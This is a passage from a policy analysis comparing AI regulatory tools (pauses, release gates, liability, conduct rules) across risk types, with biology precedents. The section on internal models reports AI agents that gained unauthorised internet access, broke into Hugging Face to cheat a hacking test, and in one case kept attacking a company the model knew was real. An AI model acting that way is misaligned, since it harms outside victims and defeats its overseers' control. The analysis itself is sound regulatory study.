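Chips and methods can keep improving while training stops. Suppose that the computing power available to the largest developer doubles each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold. After a one-year pause, the developer could start a run

2 × 3 = 6

times as effective as the last one. Society would have gained a year, but it would meet a year's progress in a single step, without the intermediate models that might have revealed problems. For a two-week pause, the same sum gives about 7%, which is too little to worry about.

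A real pause would probably slow the methods too, because researchers need large runs to learn which ideas work at scale. If methods improved only 1.5-fold, the jump would be threefold. Governments could also restrict the supply of computing power. The U.S. Senate already has one bill on the subject, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

A law could also end the pause gradually. If it let the effective size of the largest training run double every three months, developers would take about 22 months to catch up with the size they would have reached without a pause, because that size would itself have kept growing sixfold a year. Officials could test each new model along the way. A gradual restart would deal with most of the objection, but only if the authority could measure effective size, which depends on better methods as well as raw training compute.

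### Checking a halt in another country

The Ban Superintelligence Act would also direct the United States to seek agreements preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. Large data centres are hard to hide, but it is much harder to see what their chips are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers, so an inspector who measured only electricity use could not tell the two apart.

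How much cheating matters depends on where the limit lies. Suppose a country has a site with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and secretly diverts 5% of them. Together the diverted chips perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁸) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months, and inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing. A run of 10²⁵ would take only 58 days. Since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors might have to account for almost every chip.

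Governments are a long way from this. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which would let the two countries tell each other about accidents but not inspect each other's data centres. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of relying on promises, because it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union joined it while running a huge secret weapons programme. An unverified AI halt would similarly restrain the countries that meant to comply and mislead them about whether the others were complying.

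### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The committee was worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The request had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists followed it.

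The committee had also called for an international meeting to decide what should come next. Scientists at that meeting, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, replaced most of the pause with provisional rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger, but kept the riskiest experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976. These required secure laboratories for riskier work and, for some experiments, weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The NIH began to relax the rules within a few years, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

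The pause on recombinant DNA experiments before the Asilomar conference is the best precedent for a voluntary pause, though the conditions were unusually favourable. The field was small, public money paid for most of the work and hardly anyone had a product to sell. The pause covered a short list of experiments, and its organisers had planned how to end it. AI companies have far more money at stake, and nobody has yet set a date for a comparable conference on ending an AI pause.

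The pause on gain-of-function research had more gaps. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories involving anthrax and bird flu, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the respiratory system. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue, and the NIH later exempted several of the projects it had halted, including some on MERS.

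The pause lasted 38 months, until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a system in which a panel weighs the risks and benefits of an experiment before the government funds it. But the funding agency decided which proposals to send to the panel, and only a handful reached it over the next five years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy.

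## Which risks can each kind of rule reach?

AI rules have gaps like those in the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research, and the gaps vary with the risk. To find them, we can ask when the harm begins, whether anyone can see and trace it, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the responsible party can pay. Shavell's theory of liability already covers the ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit. Timing and reversibility matter more for release gates, because they can only stop harm that begins after release.

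### Unfair and faulty decisions

Suppose two employers use the same model to screen job applicants. The first sets a high cut-off, and the model passes 60% of men and 45% of women. The women's rate is 0.75 of the men's, which is below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough test for discrimination. The second employer sets a low cut-off, and the model passes 90% of men and 84% of women, a ratio of 0.93. An official who tested the model before release could not have predicted this difference, because it comes from the cut-offs the employers chose.

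Conduct rules work well against discrimination by hiring software. The harm begins when an employer uses the model, the employer's own records can reveal it, and a court can order compensation that most employers can afford. The rules' weakness is that applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and New York City's bias-audit law has done little to change that.

The danger also depends little on how advanced the system is. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and used the result to claim welfare debts that many of them did not owe. A spreadsheet could have done the arithmetic, so no compute threshold would have applied. The government knew whom it had charged and could afford to pay them back, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million. But refunds could not undo all the harm. A royal commission later heard about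 people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

### Harm that builds up across many firms

Some harms are hard to see in any one company's records. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million.

If all ten employers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, a fifth of good applicants can't get a job with any of them, even though no employer has become less accurate.

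A release gate would do little here, because the model might pass every test and cause harm only once it was widely used. Liability would also be hard to establish, because no single employer caused the exclusion. American courts have occasionally worked around this kind of problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not tell which company had made it, so California's Supreme Court let them recover from the makers in proportion to market share. That worked because every maker sold the same compound. AI models differ, and a graduate who can't find work may be unemployed because of several models or an ordinary recession.

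Better information is probably the most useful tool. Ball suggests that frontier developers share data on how people use their models with the government and the public, so that economists can study the effects on jobs. Competition law could stop a whole industry from relying on one supplier. A pause would slow these harms, but it would leave existing models in use and delay much else.

### Misuse by customers

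Misuse also begins after release, but release rules can do more about it because testers can attack a model's safeguards beforehand. An authority can also require a developer to give the riskiest abilities only to vetted users. However, criminals keep looking for new ways round the safeguards after a model is approved. The developer of a closed model can watch for this, block accounts and improve its filters, so a continuing duty to monitor is at least as important as the first approval. Suing is seldom worthwhile, even for a victim who can find the criminal.

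Customers who modify a model can raise the risk by making it more capable or by weakening its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to, according to Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. These customers are too numerous and varied for one set of rules to suit them all. Williams and colleagues therefore expect that governments will have to make the original developers reduce the risk, for example by limiting which modifications they allow. They would add duties for customers only where customers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A developer can enforce limits on modification while customers reach the model through its own service, but not if it publishes the weights.

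### Models that never leave the developer

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the earliest signs to May, when agents in training began to communicate with one another and reach the internet without permission. Staff noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how much it mattered.

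From 10 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part two days later. It called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and later a "warning shot". It said its customers' data was unaffected.

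A release gate could not have prevented this. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), "was never intended for public release", so it would never have reached a gate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, had just passed an informal gate. OpenAI had released it to the public on 9 July, after the government's tests, but was running it internally with weaker safeguards.

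OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July 2026 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It took credentials from a company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data | The model recognised that the systems were real and carried on |
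| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials | The model considered that this might be real, then persuaded itself it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | It broke into another company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and tried to notify the three victims on 27 July, but could reach only two, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic mainly blames a set-up error that gave the models internet access they had been told they didn't have. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is reasonable for the internal research model but generous to Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a company it knew to be real.

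Both developers could afford to compensate their victims, so liability rules could reach them. But the companies Anthropic contacted learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic looked for them and told the companies. A law that relied on victims to sue would have missed those break-ins, and it might discourage the next developer from looking, as Ramakrishnan fears.

These incidents also expose a problem with the draft SAFE AI Act's proposal to test models before internal deployment. Such tests come earlier than a release review, but in July the danger came from the tests themselves. Requiring more tests without safe places to run them could increase that danger. A conduct rule could require secure test environments and live monitoring from the start of training. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached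 Hugging Face. The rule could also require an official to approve these arrangements before a training run or a dangerous test begins.

Current laws only partly cover companies' internal use of AI models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The federal bill would forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not apply to a model used only inside the company. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't specify how much use is extensive. Regulators also receive quarterly summaries, but not the test results behind them.

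It is less certain whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this one of the Act's most challenging questions. Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most working internal systems, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But developers must give the EU a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market.

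Internal models also change without any launch that could trigger a review. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a system in January and adjusts it daily in February. By March it may be far more capable, though the company considered each change too small to report. Resident inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants, would be more likely to notice the overall change. But strict rules on internal use could slow ordinary research, including safety research, because the same work is often both useful output and an experiment.

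### Stolen and published weights

As Smith noted, a release gate also comes too late to prevent theft, so security standards have to apply from the start of training. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that outsiders got into Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it. They didn't take the model's weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out, which nobody could do to a thief with a copy. A victim of an attack might sue the developer for careless security, but would first have to show that the attacker had used the stolen model.

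The case for deciding before release is strongest when a developer publishes the weights on purpose. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, says that after release a closed developer can detect misuse, improve its safeguards, control access and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up all of these permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off many casual users, but a developer cannot make people install a fix. A later audit or lawsuit may show who was careless, but it can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

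The benefits of open-weight models are also hard to replace. These models let a hospital or bank keep its data on its own computers, and they allow safety research that needs direct access to the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. In 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change as models improved. These benefits are a reason to keep the release rule narrow. It could cover only models that pass a threshold for dangerous ability and leave developers free to publish weaker ones.

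### Models from abroad

A gate on open weights binds only the developers in its own country, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. How much this matters depends on how far they trail the closed models that American companies sell. Estimates differ:

- Epoch AI put the average gap in overall ability at four months between January and May 2026. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October analysis gives six to seven months for cyber ability.
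- UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.
- CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
- *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

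The last result may explain some of the disagreement, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not. The private figure probably reflects real ability better, but even that figure is well under a year.

The gap can also be shorter for a single dangerous skill. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that, in one attempt out of ten, the model completed a full attack on the small test network that Claude Mythos Preview had first beaten in April. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

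An American gate therefore gains several months at best, and keeping defenders out uses up some of that time. Suppose an equally capable foreign model will appear in five months. If the authority withholds the American model from everyone for two months, defenders lose 40% of the time they could have spent using it to find and repair weaknesses. They lose none if the authority gives them immediate access and delays only everyone else's. This calculation changes if the foreign developer relies on distillation, because delaying the American model would then delay the foreign one too.

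Strict release rules in the United States could also push customers towards foreign models that no American official has approved. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. It attributed their popularity partly to price. In the UK institute's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

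Conduct rules can at least reach the companies that use these models. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the administration has considered making American firms disclose their use of Chinese AI, without restricting it. Disclosure might persuade a bank to change supplier but would have no effect on a criminal. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because a government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than a download.

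### Should the law regulate uses or models?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would direct most rules at how people use AI. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argued that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing the setting. A polite email asking someone to open an attachment may be ordinary marketing or the start of a fraud. The model that writes it has no access to the attachment or the sender's identity, so a developer could stop the fraud only by making the model refuse many honest requests. The email provider can check both and block the message, whichever model wrote it.

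The spread of foreign open-weight models strengthens their argument. A rule about American models doesn't stop an attacker who uses a Chinese one, but a better spam filter or a bank's check on a large transfer still works. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting powerful models to a few companies could make society more fragile, because fewer people could build defences and a single failure would matter more.

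OpenAI's investigation of the July breach gives them some support. In a later test, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls.

But OpenAI had chosen the unsafe setting. It was the developer, the tester and the only user, so a law aimed at customers or particular industries would have had nobody to regulate. Ordinary hacking law isn't well suited to such a case either, because it mainly punishes deliberate break-ins. Ball argues more broadly that even well-designed rules on use would be insufficient and can easily become onerous. Customers can't make a model resistant to manipulation or study its alignment before it exists. The company-based rules he prefers would also cover models that a developer keeps to itself.

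Defences at the point of use also need time to work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A browser company can respond by shipping updates faster, but a health service facing a new virus has much less room to adapt, and the attacker might need to succeed only once.

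Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore most persuasive about frequent harms that defenders can learn from, such as fraud and unfair hiring. Their approach is weakest when the developer itself causes the harm, or when the first disaster could be too large to recover from. Someone who expects defences to keep pace with attacks will see few risks of such a disaster, and so little need for gates.

| Risk | Disclosure, standards and audits | Liability | Approval before release | Approval before training, or a pause |
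|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair or faulty decisions | Strong: checks can cover the actual use | Strong if people know software was involved, as most users can pay | Weak: the fault often lies in how someone uses the model | Weak: simple systems cause the same harm |
| Harm built up across firms | Moderate: usage data can reveal a pattern | Weak: victims can't trace it to one firm | Weak: each model may pass on its own | Moderate: it slows the change, but existing models stay in use |
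| Misuse by customers | Moderate: closed developers can monitor and block users | Weak against criminals, better against careless developers | Moderate: testers can attack the safeguards and officials can limit access | Moderate: it delays new abilities but leaves old ones available |
| Harm from a model inside its developer | Strong if containment rules apply from the start of training | Moderate: developers can pay for smaller harms, but victims may never trace them | None: the harm comes first, and some models are never released | Strong if inspectors can see the work |
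| Theft of weights | Strong: security standards can make theft harder | Weak: victims must link the attack to the theft, and the thief may be out of reach | None: the thief doesn't wait for release | Moderate: officials can check security before there is anything to steal |
| Publication of weights | Weak: an audit can't recall copies | Weak: copies are hard to trace and the harm may exceed anyone's assets | Strong: this is the last chance to stop it | Moderate: it works, but also stops models that would have stayed closed |
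| Models from outside the law's reach | Moderate: it binds domestic businesses but not criminals | Weak: courts struggle to collect from foreign developers | Weak: people can download the weights anyway | Weak unless the other country takes part |
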